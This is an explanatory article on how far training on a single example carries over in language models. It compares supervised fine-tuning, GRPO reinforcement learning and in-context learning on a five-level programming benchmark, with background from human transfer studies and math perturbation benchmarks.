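# How far training on a single example carries over: recall, near transfer and far transfer in language models

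## What it means to learn from one example

Language models learn most of their abilities from very large amounts of text, and developers then train them further on smaller collections of solved problems, conversations or facts. The effect of this further training is usually measured by a benchmark score, the share of unseen test problems that the model gets right. If the score rises by ten points after training on a thousand problems, it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether particular problems taught the model something reusable or whether almost any thousand problems would have produced the same rise. Researchers who study single examples ask the narrower question of which other problems a model solves better after training on one particular example, and how different those problems can be from it.

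*The Generalization Spectrum* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a competitive programming problem about a maze game, played on a grid with two rows and many columns. The player has to walk from the top left cell to the bottom right one. Cells switch one at a time between ground and lava, which the player cannot cross, and after every switch the program must print whether a route still exists. With up to 100,000 columns and 100,000 switches, searching the whole grid each time could take more than ten billion steps. But as long as the start and end cells stay clear, the way is blocked exactly when some lava cell in the top row touches a lava cell in the bottom row, directly or diagonally. A faster program can therefore just keep a count of such pairs, since each switch affects at most three of them.

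Suppose a model trains on this problem together with a solution in Python. A researcher could then set it any of these tasks:

- the maze problem again, in Python;
- the maze problem, with the solution wanted in C++;
- a problem about a maintenance trolley on two parallel railway lines whose segments close and reopen, which the same program solves without any change;
- a problem about the smallest number of buses needed to get from one city to another, which also concerns paths through a network but needs a different solution;
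- a problem picked at random from the same pool, with no intended connection to the maze.

The maze is the seed problem, the training problem to which the researcher relates all the others. Exact recall is success on the maze itself. Near transfer is success on the same task in another programming language or set in another story. Far transfer is success on a different problem that shares the maze's family of algorithms or only its domain. The seed's generalisation radius is the greatest distance at which training on it still helps.

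In programming tests, a model shows "recall" by writing a program that passes, even if the program looks nothing like the one it trained on. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter notion, reserving "memorization" for the ability to generate near-exact copies of training examples. A model could do well on exact recall and still have memorised little in that sense.

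### How a model can learn from an example

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Its weights, often billions of numbers, determine those probabilities. Fine-tuning adjusts these weights after the model's main training, for instance by training a general-purpose model further on solved programming problems.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the developer supplies the answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce it token by token. For a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training lowers the loss

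$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the correct next token, with the prompt and the earlier part of the answer already in place. Say the reference solution to the maze problem has the variable name "count" at some point. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.5, it adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the program works. A solution that called the variable "blocked" would pass the same tests, but SFT makes that name less likely, because the given answer has another word there.

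Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts. The model writes several programs for the maze problem, and a computer runs each one on the tests. A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. In mathematics, the check can compare the final answer with the known one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists both checks among the rewards that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1-Zero, along with a reward for following the required format. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) contrasts this approach with teaching a model to follow reasoning examples that people have selected.

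The reward still has to become a change in the weights. Most of the reinforcement learning discussed below uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a variant of an older algorithm called PPO. PPO trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt is likely to turn out, so that the algorithm can tell a better result from a worse one than expected. GRPO drops that network and compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $R^1, \dots, R^G$, the advantage of attempt $i$, in the form that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives, is

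$$\hat{A}^i = \frac{R^i - \operatorname{mean}(R^1, \dots, R^G)}{\operatorname{std}(R^1, \dots, R^G)}.$$

If the model makes eight attempts at the maze problem and two are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight in the standard deviation gives 1.62 and −0.54.) Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so the update makes the tokens of the two correct programs more likely and those of the six wrong programs less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability very far in one step, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting from a fixed reference version of itself.

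If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem in that round. This matters a good deal for training on one example, because a model that never solves the example has no correct attempt to reinforce. When the results are mixed, the rarer outcome gets the larger weight. For example, with one success in eight, the correct attempt has an advantage of 2.65. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) says that comparing attempts within a group keeps the training signal reliable even where rewards are sparse. But the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats dividing by the standard deviation as a source of bias, because a low deviation inflates the advantages.

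In-context learning (ICL) does not change the model's weights. The user puts the maze problem and its solution into the prompt, adds the railway problem underneath, and asks for a program. Whatever the model gets from the maze example lasts only while that example stays in the prompt. ICL is a useful comparison for both kinds of training because it shows what the model can do when the example is available in the prompt.

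Researchers commonly compare these methods by pass@1, the probability that a single sampled answer is correct. Models produce different answers on different tries, so researchers sample several and average. If two of eight sampled programs pass, the estimate for that problem is 0.25. With a true probability of 0.25, an estimate from eight samples has a standard error of about 0.15. Zhang and colleagues draw eight samples for each problem and average over 64 problems at each distance, which reduces the sampling error to about 0.02. Researchers would need far more samples per problem to measure how far one individual problem carries over than to measure the average.

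### Near and far transfer in psychology

The terms "near transfer" and "far transfer" come from the study of human learning. A book from the National Academies Press describes an early theory in which near transfer is from one school task to a highly similar one, and far transfer is from school subjects to settings outside school. According to this theory, teachers could encourage both by choosing exercises that share elements with the later task.

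The classic evidence on whether people make the connection by themselves comes from *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980). Gick and Holyoak gave students the "radiation problem", devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Before seeing the problem, the students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road will explode under a large force, so he splits his army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same moment.

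In one experiment, 27 students memorised the fortress story along with two irrelevant stories and then tried the radiation problem. Of the twelve who got a hint that one of the stories might help, eleven (92%) found the solution. Of the fifteen who got no hint, three (20%) did, though two of them gave only partial solutions and reported that they had not considered using the stories. In the earlier experiments, fewer than one in ten students who had not read the fortress story found the solution. The group given the hint did much better even though both groups remembered the story about equally well, at roughly 32 and 34 of its 43 component statements. The groups were small, but the gap in success is too wide to put down to chance.

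The students without a hint had the solution in memory but mostly failed to notice that it applied. A language model trained on the maze and then given the railway faces a similar difficulty, while one that sees the maze in its prompt has had something like the hint. The parallel is loose, but it gives a reason to expect that training and ICL might carry over differently even from the same example. Gick and Holyoak also found that reading an example made students less likely to propose other kinds of solution. In another of their experiments, 28% of the students who had read no story proposed protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2% of those who had read about the fortress. If a problem had needed one of those ideas, the example could well have made students worse at solving it.

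Psychologists continued to disagree about whether far transfer happens. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, attribute this to studies that used the same term for different things. They describe nine dimensions along which a test can differ from the original learning. Three concern what the learner carries over, such as whether it is a specific procedure or a general principle. Six concern the context, including the field of knowledge, the place, the time elapsed and the purpose of the task. Because a test can be near on some dimensions and far on others, they think it is misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer.

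Programs raise the same problem. The C++ version of the maze changes the programming language but keeps the story, while a Python version of the railway changes the story but keeps the language, and no rule decides in advance which is farther from the seed. A benchmark with five distances has to choose an order, and a different order would have been defensible. "Far" transfer here also covers less distance than the students' transfer from a fortress to a tumour. The bus problem has the same format, instructions and kind of automatic check as the maze, and the two are close on most of Barnett and Ceci's dimensions of context.

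### The effect of one example

"Training on the maze helped with the railway" is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Let $s_j$ be the model's score on test item $j$, and let $S$ be the training set. The effect of training example $i$ on test item $j$ is

$$\Delta(i \to j) = \mathbb{E}[\,s_j \mid i \in S\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,s_j \mid i \notin S\,],$$

with the rest of the training set the same in both cases. The expectation averages over everything random, such as the order of the training data and the sampling of answers. Recall is the case $i = j$: how much better the model does on the maze because it trained on the maze. This subtracts whatever the model could do anyway, so a problem that it already solved every time has no measurable recall effect, however often it appeared in training. The effect can also be negative.

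A gain on the railway may not come from anything it shares with the maze. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding the maze to the training set raises pass@1 from 0.25 to 0.40 on the railway and from 0.22 to 0.30 on the randomly picked problem. The 0.08 rise on the random problem is a general gain. The model may have learned to finish its programs in time or to put the code where the checker looks for it, which it could have learned from many other training problems. Only the remaining rise of about 0.07 on the railway might come from something specific to the maze. This estimate is rough because a general gain may be larger on some problems than on others. A cleaner control is to train a second model with another problem in place of the maze and compare the two models.

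Measuring each example's effect exactly requires many training runs. For 64 training problems, it takes one run with all of them and 64 more that each leave out a different one, and each run needs repeating because training is partly random. Researchers are therefore interested in influence estimates, which approximate an example's effect from the gradients without retraining.

Most experiments take one of two less demanding approaches, both of which are called learning from a single example. One is to train only on a single example. This makes the comparison simple, because any difference from the model before this training must come from the example or from the act of training. But the model is trained on the same problem repeatedly, which ordinary training avoids, and the comparison doesn't separate what the example taught from the general gain due to training.

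The other route is to train on many examples together and test the model on variants of each one. Zhang and colleagues do this with 64 seed problems and measure gain as the trained model's score minus the untrained model's. This is closer to how developers train models, but the comparison removes all 64 seeds at once and never the maze alone. Attributing the gain on the railway to the maze is still fairly convincing, because only one of the 64 seeds has the same solution. Attribution is weaker for more distant problems. Fifteen of the seeds have a partner in the data structures family, for example, so any of the fifteen might have helped with any of those partners. Zhang and colleagues describe their randomly picked problems as a measure of what a single sample adds to overall ability in the domain, but the gain on those problems can only be attributed to the whole set of 64.

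Experiments on how far one example carries over use both designs. The programming benchmark trains on 64 seed problems and relies on the pairing, whereas the best-known work in mathematics trains on a single problem. A gain on unrelated problems can therefore be traced to one problem in the mathematics work, but only to all 64 together in the programming benchmark.

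## A test with five distances from each training problem

The programming benchmark, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 under the name Generalization Spectrum, has five levels. They differ in how much a test problem has in common with its seed. The two can share four things:

- the format of the code, which in practice means the programming language;
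- the narrative, the story in which the statement presents the task;
- the executable specification, which covers the layout of input and output, the algorithm of the reference solution and the tests that a program has to pass;
- the family of algorithms, such as dynamic programming or graph theory.

At D0, the test problem is the seed itself and shares all four. Each later level drops one, until no intended connection remains at D4.

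| Level | Still shared with the seed | The maze example |
|---|---|---|
| D0, exact recall | format, narrative, specification, family | the maze, in Python |
| D1, near transfer | narrative, specification, family | the maze, in C++ |
| D2, near transfer | specification, family | the trolley on two railway lines |
| D3, far transfer | family | the smallest number of buses |
| D4, far transfer | nothing by design | a tree with one extra edge |

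At D1, only the requested language changes. The railway problem at D2 has the same limits on the number of segments and events as the maze problem, the same input order and the same "Yes" or "No" output. The program that counts touching pairs of lava cells therefore passes unchanged.

That program does not help at D3. The bus problem describes a country whose cities form a tree, with exactly one road path between any two of them, and asks for the smallest number of buses needed to travel between each of many pairs of cities. A fast solution works out how far towards the root of the tree one bus can take a passenger from each city, and uses this to work out how far two, four or eight buses can. Zhang and colleagues describe the link to the maze as graph traversal and shortest paths. But the two problems share only one tag, data structures, on Codeforces, the contest website where both appeared.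 Codeforces lists the maze under data structures, disjoint sets and implementation, and the bus problem under binary search, data structures and trees.

The D4 example also concerns a tree. Someone adds one road between two points, and the program must decide whether a path with exactly $k$ steps leads from $a$ to $b$, where the path may repeat steps. Going back and forth along a road lengthens any path by two. The program therefore only has to find the shortest path without the new road and the shortest path that uses it in each direction, then check whether any of these lengths is at most $k$ and differs from $k$ by an even number. Like the maze, this is a yes-or-no question about whether a path exists after a change to a network, so a reader could easily judge it closer to the maze than the bus problem is.

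D2 is also less clearly a step beyond D1 than the scheme implies. If each level drops one more attribute, the retellings at D2 should change the programming language too, but they probably stay in Python. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues add a hint to the D2 prompt that only the problem description differs from the example. Before any training, their second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, solves 18% of the seeds in Python, 2% of the same seeds in C++, and 16% of the retellings. It would be unlikely to solve that many retellings if it had to write them in C++.

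### Building the benchmark

Zhang and colleagues took their 64 seeds from three existing collections of Codeforces problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, and kept only problems on which it had passed fewer than 60% of the test cases on average before training. They also required at least one correct program in eight attempts, which gives GRPO a success to reinforce. They used problems that the model failed in all 32 of 32 attempts for a separate experiment.

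The filters favour problems the model can already solve sometimes. A problem it solves one time in twenty has about a one in three chance of passing the eight-attempt filter ($1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$), and one it solves one time in four has a 90% chance. Before training, the model solves the seeds 26% of the time. Much of the gain from training at D0 may therefore be greater reliability on problems the model could already solve sometimes.

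Zhang and colleagues started from recent problems to reduce contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's earlier training data. But the maze problem was already public by March 2020, when the Codeforces user SPyofgame (2020) asked for an alternative to the published solution in *How to solve (1292A — NEKO's Maze Game) using DSU*. Alibaba trained Qwen3 years later, quite possibly on text that included the maze and its solutions. This doesn't directly inflate the measured gains, because they are measured against what the model could do beforehand. But training on the maze may have revived something half-learned instead of teaching something new.

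Only D2 needed newly written problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 first tried to solve each original, and the problem was kept only if one of three attempts succeeded. GPT-5.2 then wrote a statement with an entirely different story but the same input and output format and the same solution logic. Google's Gemini-3-Pro checked whether the solution and tests still applied. About 85% of the retellings passed this review the first time, and the rest passed after being rewritten. Gemini-3-Pro then solved each retelling without seeing the original, and its program had to pass the original tests.

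The fresh solution is the most convincing of these checks. Zhang and colleagues also confirmed that the original solution passes all the new problem's tests, but those are the original tests, so it would pass them even if the new story described a different task. They also read a tenth of the retellings themselves to check for unnatural or ambiguous wording.

For D3 they sorted problems into 30 categories of algorithm, grouped into six families. A GPT model assigned the categories for problems with a Codeforces difficulty rating of up to 2000, and they used the website's own tags for problems rated higher. A bipartite matching algorithm then paired as many seeds as possible with candidates that shared a family, without using any problem twice. It found a partner for all 64 seeds. Of these pairs, 59 share one family and five share two.

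D4 is a random draw of 64 problems from the same source and period, leaving out those already in use. The problems at D3 and D4 had to pass the same two filters as the seeds. Zhang and colleagues give these figures for the finished set:

| Level | Average difficulty rating | Text similarity to the seed | Tag overlap with the seed | Pass@1 before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 1706 | – | – | 0.26 |
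| D1 | 1706 | 1.000 | 100% | 0.24 |
| D2 | 1736 | 0.513 | 100% | 0.29 |
| D3 | 1905 | 0.373 | 100% | 0.24 |
| D4 | 2076 | 0.346 | 17.2% | 0.22 |

Text similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors a language model produced for the two statements, and it equals 1 for identical texts. The ratings at D2 are estimates by GPT-5. Some of the other figures follow from how the levels were built, because D1 reuses the seed's statement and the matching algorithm chose the D3 problems for their shared families. The similarity of 0.513 at D2 is more informative, because light paraphrases would have scored much closer to 1. D3 and D4 are almost equally far from the seeds in wording. The difference of 0.027 between them is small compared with the standard deviation across pairs, which is about 0.095 at both levels.

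### From scores to a profile

Let $r_i(M)$ be the untrained model's pass@1 at level $i$, and $r_i(M_S)$ its pass@1 after learning from the seed set $S$. Zhang and colleagues define the gain and the normalised gain as

$$\text{Gain}(i) = r_i(M_S) - r_i(M), \qquad \text{Gain}_n(i) = \frac{\text{Gain}(i)}{1 - r_i(M)}.$$

The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved. For example, a rise from 0.24 to 0.34 covers 13% of the distance to a perfect score, while a rise from 0.90 to 1.00 covers all of it. Two further numbers summarise the levels beyond the seed. The area under the spectrum is the average gain,

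$$\text{AUS} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} \text{Gain}(i),$$

and the near-far gap compares the normalised gains at the two near levels with those at the two far ones (here $g_i$ stands for the normalised gain at level $i$):

$$\text{N-F}_n = \frac{g_1 + g_2}{2} - \frac{g_3 + g_4}{2}.$$

At one checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training), GRPO had raised pass@1 on the seeds to 0.80. The model scored 0.72, 0.49, 0.34 and 0.37 on D1 to D4, compared with 0.24, 0.29, 0.24 and 0.22 before training. The gains are 0.48, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.15, and their average, the area under the spectrum, is 0.23. Dividing each gain by the room for improvement (1 minus the score before training) gives 0.63, 0.28, 0.13 and 0.19. These normalized gains average 0.46 for the near levels (D1 and D2) and 0.16 for the far levels (D3 and D4), so the near-far gap is 0.30.

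Neither summary can replace the four gains. A method that gains 0.40 at D1 and nothing elsewhere has the same area under the spectrum as one that gains 0.10 at every level. The near-far gap distinguishes those two, but it also grows if a method makes the model worse at distant problems. Zhang and colleagues report a D4 score of 0.22 for the untrained model in their main results and 0.19 in another experiment, so a gain of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily be noise.

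### Comparing methods at matched recall

Further training tends to raise recall and transfer together. As GRPO raised the model's score on the seeds from 0.41 to 0.80, its score on their C++ versions rose from 0.34 to 0.72. A late checkpoint of one method would therefore probably look better at transfer than an early checkpoint of another, just because it had learned more of the seeds. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues test checkpoints on D0 during training and compare methods only where their D0 scores are about equal, at levels from 0.4 to 0.8. ICL has no checkpoints, so they compare it at the D0 score its examples produce, which is 0.65 when the prompt contains the seed and its solution.

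They call this matched memorisation, but "matched recall" is a better description because any passing program counts at D0. Only SFT trains on the text of the reference solution, so at the same D0 score the SFT model has probably memorised much more of that text than the GRPO model. The score is also an average, so a model can score 0.6 by solving about 38 seeds every time and the rest never, or by solving every seed six times in ten.

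SFT and GRPO were matched on recall, but not on the number of training steps or the learning rate. SFT took 900 steps to reach a D0 score of about 0.6 and GRPO took 170, although each GRPO step also requires eight attempts at every problem. The learning rate, which controls how far the weights move in each step, was twenty times higher for SFT. The protocol shows which method produces more transfer for a given level of recall. Finding which produces more for a given amount of computing would require a different comparison, and the ranking might change.

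### Uneven distances

The largest jump on the scale is from D2 problems, which need exactly the seed's program, to D3 problems, which need a different one. The benchmark has nothing in between, such as a version of the maze where the player can also move diagonally. Lava would then block the way exactly when it filled both cells of some column, so a program would have to count full columns instead of touching pairs. A model that had picked up the idea of counting obstacles would need only a small change to its program, while a model that had learned to reproduce the maze program would fail. If a method's gains stop after D2, its generalisation radius could lie anywhere between D2 and D3.

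D2 problems may also be closer to the training problems than their new stories make them seem. They keep the same limits, input format and output format, so a model could recognise the maze problem from the technical part of the railway problem alone.

The pairs at D3 are loosely matched. Most share only one broad family, such as data structures, greedy algorithms or mathematics. Zhang and colleagues tested whether automatic selectors could find the seed paired with each test problem. One selector, a language model that read the full statements of all 64 seeds, found the right seed for every D2 problem and for none of the D3 problems. They attribute the D3 result to a failure to recognise algorithmic similarity. A simpler explanation is that there may be no uniquely right seed to find, since data structures alone has fifteen pairs and the matching algorithm could have paired many problems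 differently.

SFT and reinforcement learning use all 64 seeds at once, so the D3 pairing doesn't affect their scores. Shuffling the pairs would leave the average over the D3 problems unchanged. For these methods, D3 measures success on problems whose families occur somewhere in the training set. Much the same is true of D4, whose problems cover 23 of the 27 categories found among the seeds. So there is little reason to expect a larger gain at D3 than at D4, and in the GRPO example the gain was larger at D4. The pairing does matter for ICL, which uses only one seed at a time.

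Problems also get harder with distance. The average D4 problem is rated 370 points above the average seed, and Codeforces rates the maze at 1400 and its D3 partner at 2800. A smaller gain on distant problems could therefore be due to their difficulty as well as to weaker transfer. The difference in difficulty matters less than the ratings suggest, because the filters selected problems by how often the model solved them, and its initial success rate is 0.22 on D4 compared with 0.26 on the seeds. Still, the model may improve more easily on one problem than on another that it initially solves just as often.

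### Tests that alter benchmark problems

Another way to look for memorisation is to change the problems in a well-known benchmark and see whether models still solve them. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 grade-school questions from the GSM8K benchmark into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the scores on the altered versions, often by more than one standard deviation. New numbers lowered scores more than new names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation, but they tested finished models and could not compare them with versions from before a given question entered the training data. In the Generalization Spectrum, the researchers choose the training problems and know how the model did before it trained on them.

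Newer models can be much less affected by such changes. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, lost only 1.3 percentage points on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems when it reasoned in words, according to *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026). Other recent tests change problems in different ways. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 GSM8K problems with new names or with numbers in another format, such as "60 percent" for "60%", and counts how often a right answer turns wrong. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changes only how a problem is presented. *ReverseMath* (2026) makes a larger change, hiding one of the numbers in a problem and giving the original answer instead, so the model has to work backwards.

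*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to linking tests with training examples. It uses 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a benchmark of American high school competition problems, some from the public training set and some from the test set. Doctoral students wrote two variations of each problem, both with small edits. The original method still solves the simple variation but not the hard one. MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 32% of the originals from the training set and 5% of those from the test set. On the simple variations, it solved 7% and 8%. Its advantage on the training problems disappeared after changes that were mostly just new numbers, which looks like recall with hardly any near transfer. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta, the advantage fell from 21 percentage points to 9. This evidence is indirect,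 because the problems from the two sets may differ in difficulty and the models' developers may have trained on either set.

The hard variations cover part of the gap between D2 and D3. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The chance that those three sat in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the variation, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the solver must find the chance that the first sat next to the second and the second next to the third. The answer is 1/36, because the second presenter must sit in the middle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in ten of twenty attempts, and in about three of those it treated the problem as the original one.

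All 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested did worse on the hard variations than on the originals. Putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt helped nearly all of them on the simple variations. On the hard ones it corrected some answers but made others wrong, so most models gained less than five points. The Generalization Spectrum has no problems comparable to these hard variations. Its wording changes before the required solution does, so a model that writes the maze program whenever it recognises the maze loses no points at D1 or D2.

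## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at equal recall

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on the 64 seeds in two ways, SFT and GRPO. SFT used a reference answer for each seed, with written reasoning followed by a Python program. GRPO used only the model's own programs and their test results.

SFT used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and GRPO used 10⁻⁶, both with batches of 64. If each batch contained every seed once, by the time the two models reached a D0 score of 0.6, the SFT model had gone through the same 64 answers about 900 times and the GRPO model had made about 1,360 attempts at each seed. The SFT model therefore had ample opportunity to memorise its answers, probably more than in ordinary use.

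For the evaluation, the model could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and each program had five seconds and 512 MB of memory per test. These are the pass@1 scores at a D0 score of about 0.6:

| | D0 (seed) | D1 (C++) | D2 (new story) | D3 (same family) | D4 (unpaired) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| SFT | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

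SFT raised scores on the C++ versions, left them almost unchanged on the retellings and slightly lowered them at D3. GRPO raised scores at every distance. With eight samples per problem, each score has a standard error of about 0.02, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.03. GRPO's lead of 0.07 at D2 is a little over two standard errors, and its leads at the other levels are more than four. But these standard errors don't include variation between training runs, and the published tables have no confidence intervals.

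At other levels of recall the scores were as follows. SFT has no complete set of results at 0.8.

| D0 level | Method | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | SFT | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | GRPO | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | SFT | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | GRPO | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | SFT | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
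| 0.7 | GRPO | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | GRPO | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

At a recall of 0.4, SFT was ahead of GRPO in C++. It reached that level after 100 steps, when its C++ score was almost as high as its score on the seeds in Python. The next 1,800 steps raised its D0 score from 0.42 to 0.69 but its C++ score by only 0.03, and they did not improve its score on the retellings. Over about the same range of recall, GRPO's C++ score rose by 0.29, nearly as much as its D0 score did. Any knowledge of the seeds' algorithms that the model gained from SFT therefore seems to have come early, since almost all the later improvement was limited to the original statement in Python.

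### Why the programs failed

At D1, Zhang and colleagues measured how often the models' C++ programs failed to compile. Averaged over training, 17.6% of the SFT model's programs failed, compared with 5.5% for GRPO. They attribute SFT's higher rate to imitation of the surface patterns of Python solutions, which they say interferes with the model's ability to write C++.

The difference in compile errors is large, but it probably explains less than half of GRPO's lead in C++. At a D0 score of 0.6, SFT solved 41% of the C++ problems. If 82.4% of its programs compiled, about half of those passed. Cutting its compile errors to GRPO's rate would then raise its score to about 47%, still well short of GRPO's 54%. This estimate is rough because the error rates are averages over training and the two methods spent different amounts of time at each level of recall. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct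 programs (RFT) gives more direct evidence against the diagnosis. Only 6.8% of the RFT model's C++ programs failed to compile, yet it solved just 40% of the C++ problems at the same recall.

For D2, GPT-5.2 sorted the failed programs by the first thing that went wrong. Its input was the problem, the reference solution, the failed program and the share of tests the program passed. The first three categories were an algorithm that doesn't fit the problem, a missed constraint or boundary case, and a mistake about the problem's structure, such as counting the wrong objects. The fourth covered everything else, such as indexing mistakes or slow code.

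| | Wrong algorithm, D0 | All sorted failures, D0 | Wrong algorithm, D2 | All sorted failures, D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 116 | 328 | 177 | 330 |
| SFT | 62 | 189 | 172 | 313 |
| GRPO | 44 | 178 | 125 | 266 |

On the seeds, both methods cut the number of wrong algorithms by around half or more. On the retellings, the GRPO model still chose 52 fewer wrong algorithms than the untrained model, but the SFT model chose only five fewer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the SFT model mostly chose the right algorithm by recognising the original statement, while GRPO taught the model more about recognising the problem's structure.

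The SFT half of this is convincing, because a model that usually picks the right algorithm for the maze but does no better than before on the railway has learned something tied to the maze's wording. The GRPO half is less certain, because a model that had become better at choosing algorithms for any problem would also make fewer wrong choices at D2. Sorting the failures at D4 in the same way would have helped to tell the two explanations apart.

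The untrained model's counts are also puzzling. It chose a wrong algorithm 116 times on the seeds and 177 times on the retellings, even though the same program solves both and the model solved the retellings slightly more often. It may have recognised some of the seeds from its earlier training, which would suggest contamination. Or the labels may be unreliable, since "wrong algorithm" and "confused structure" are not easy to tell apart.

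### The same example in the prompt

In-context learning (ICL) rules out one explanation for SFT's poor result on the retellings, that the reference answers contain little that helps with them. Zhang and colleagues put each test problem's paired seed in the prompt as if the model had just answered it, with the same reasoning and program that SFT trained on. They also ran a control with a randomly chosen seed instead.

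| | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Paired seed | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Random seed | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

With the paired seed in the prompt, the model solved 63% of the retellings. After about 900 passes through the same answers, the SFT model solved 31%. The answers clearly contain what the model needs, but SFT did not make it available when the story changed. ICL is easier, because the prompt contains only the right example. A trained model has to connect the railway to the maze with the other 63 seeds also in its weights.

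The random seed examples provide a better control than anything in the training experiments, because only the example the model sees changes. The model scored 0.40 higher at D1 and 0.42 higher at D2 with the right seed than with a random one. These gains come from the particular example, since a general benefit from seeing any solved problem would show up in both rows. A random example gave no such benefit and made the model worse at every level.

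#### Finding the right example

In practice, nobody tells the model which stored example is relevant, so Zhang and colleagues also tested ICL with seeds chosen by automatic selectors. One selector, a language model, picked the right seed for every retelling, and ICL scored 0.64 at D2. Another selector, which compared numerical representations of the texts, picked the right seed 47.5% of the time, and ICL scored 0.44. When a language model reordered that selector's top 20 candidates, the right seed came first 78% of the time, and the score was 0.55.

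These scores are about what one would expect if the model does well with the right example and badly with any other. A score of 0.63 on 47.5% of the problems and 0.21 on the rest averages 0.41, and the same calculation for 78% gives 0.54. So at D2, almost all the difference between the retrieval methods comes from how often they find the right seed.

#### Pseudocode and hints

Further experiments changed what the prompt contained besides the seed's program. One version added pseudocode, an outline of the program without the syntax of any language, and another named the key idea in a short note. A hint described how the example and the test problem were related. At D1, for example, it told the model that the problem needed the same algorithm in a different programming language. The numbers here are percentages of answers that passed:

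| In the prompt | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.0 | 24.0 | 29.0 | 22.5 | 19.0 |
| Program | 66.4 | 56.6 | 64.4 | 11.5 | 11.3 |
| Program and full reasoning | 65.0 | 57.0 | 63.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Program and pseudocode | 73.6 | 63.3 | 71.1 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Program and key idea | 71.5 | 63.9 | 69.7 | 9.8 | 12.7 |
| Program and hint | 67.6 | 62.9 | 71.7 | 11.9 | 14.1 |
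| Program, pseudocode and hint | 70.9 | 68.0 | 80.1 | 9.6 | 11.3 |

Adding the full reasoning to the program did not improve scores, but adding pseudocode or a statement of the key idea raised them by five to seven points at the first three levels. The hint helped about as much at D1 and D2. Most of Gick and Holyoak's students needed a hint to notice the connection, but the model seems to find it without one most of the time when the example is in the prompt.

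None of these additions brought D3 or D4 back to the level of the untrained model with no example. At D3, the hint may have misled the model, because it described the two problems as having a similar algorithmic approach when most of the pairs share only a broad family. At D4, the model still did worse than with no example, even though the hint described the problems as unrelated. A false analogy is therefore unlikely to fully explain the drop. The longer prompt may distract the model, or the model may imitate the style of the earlier answer.

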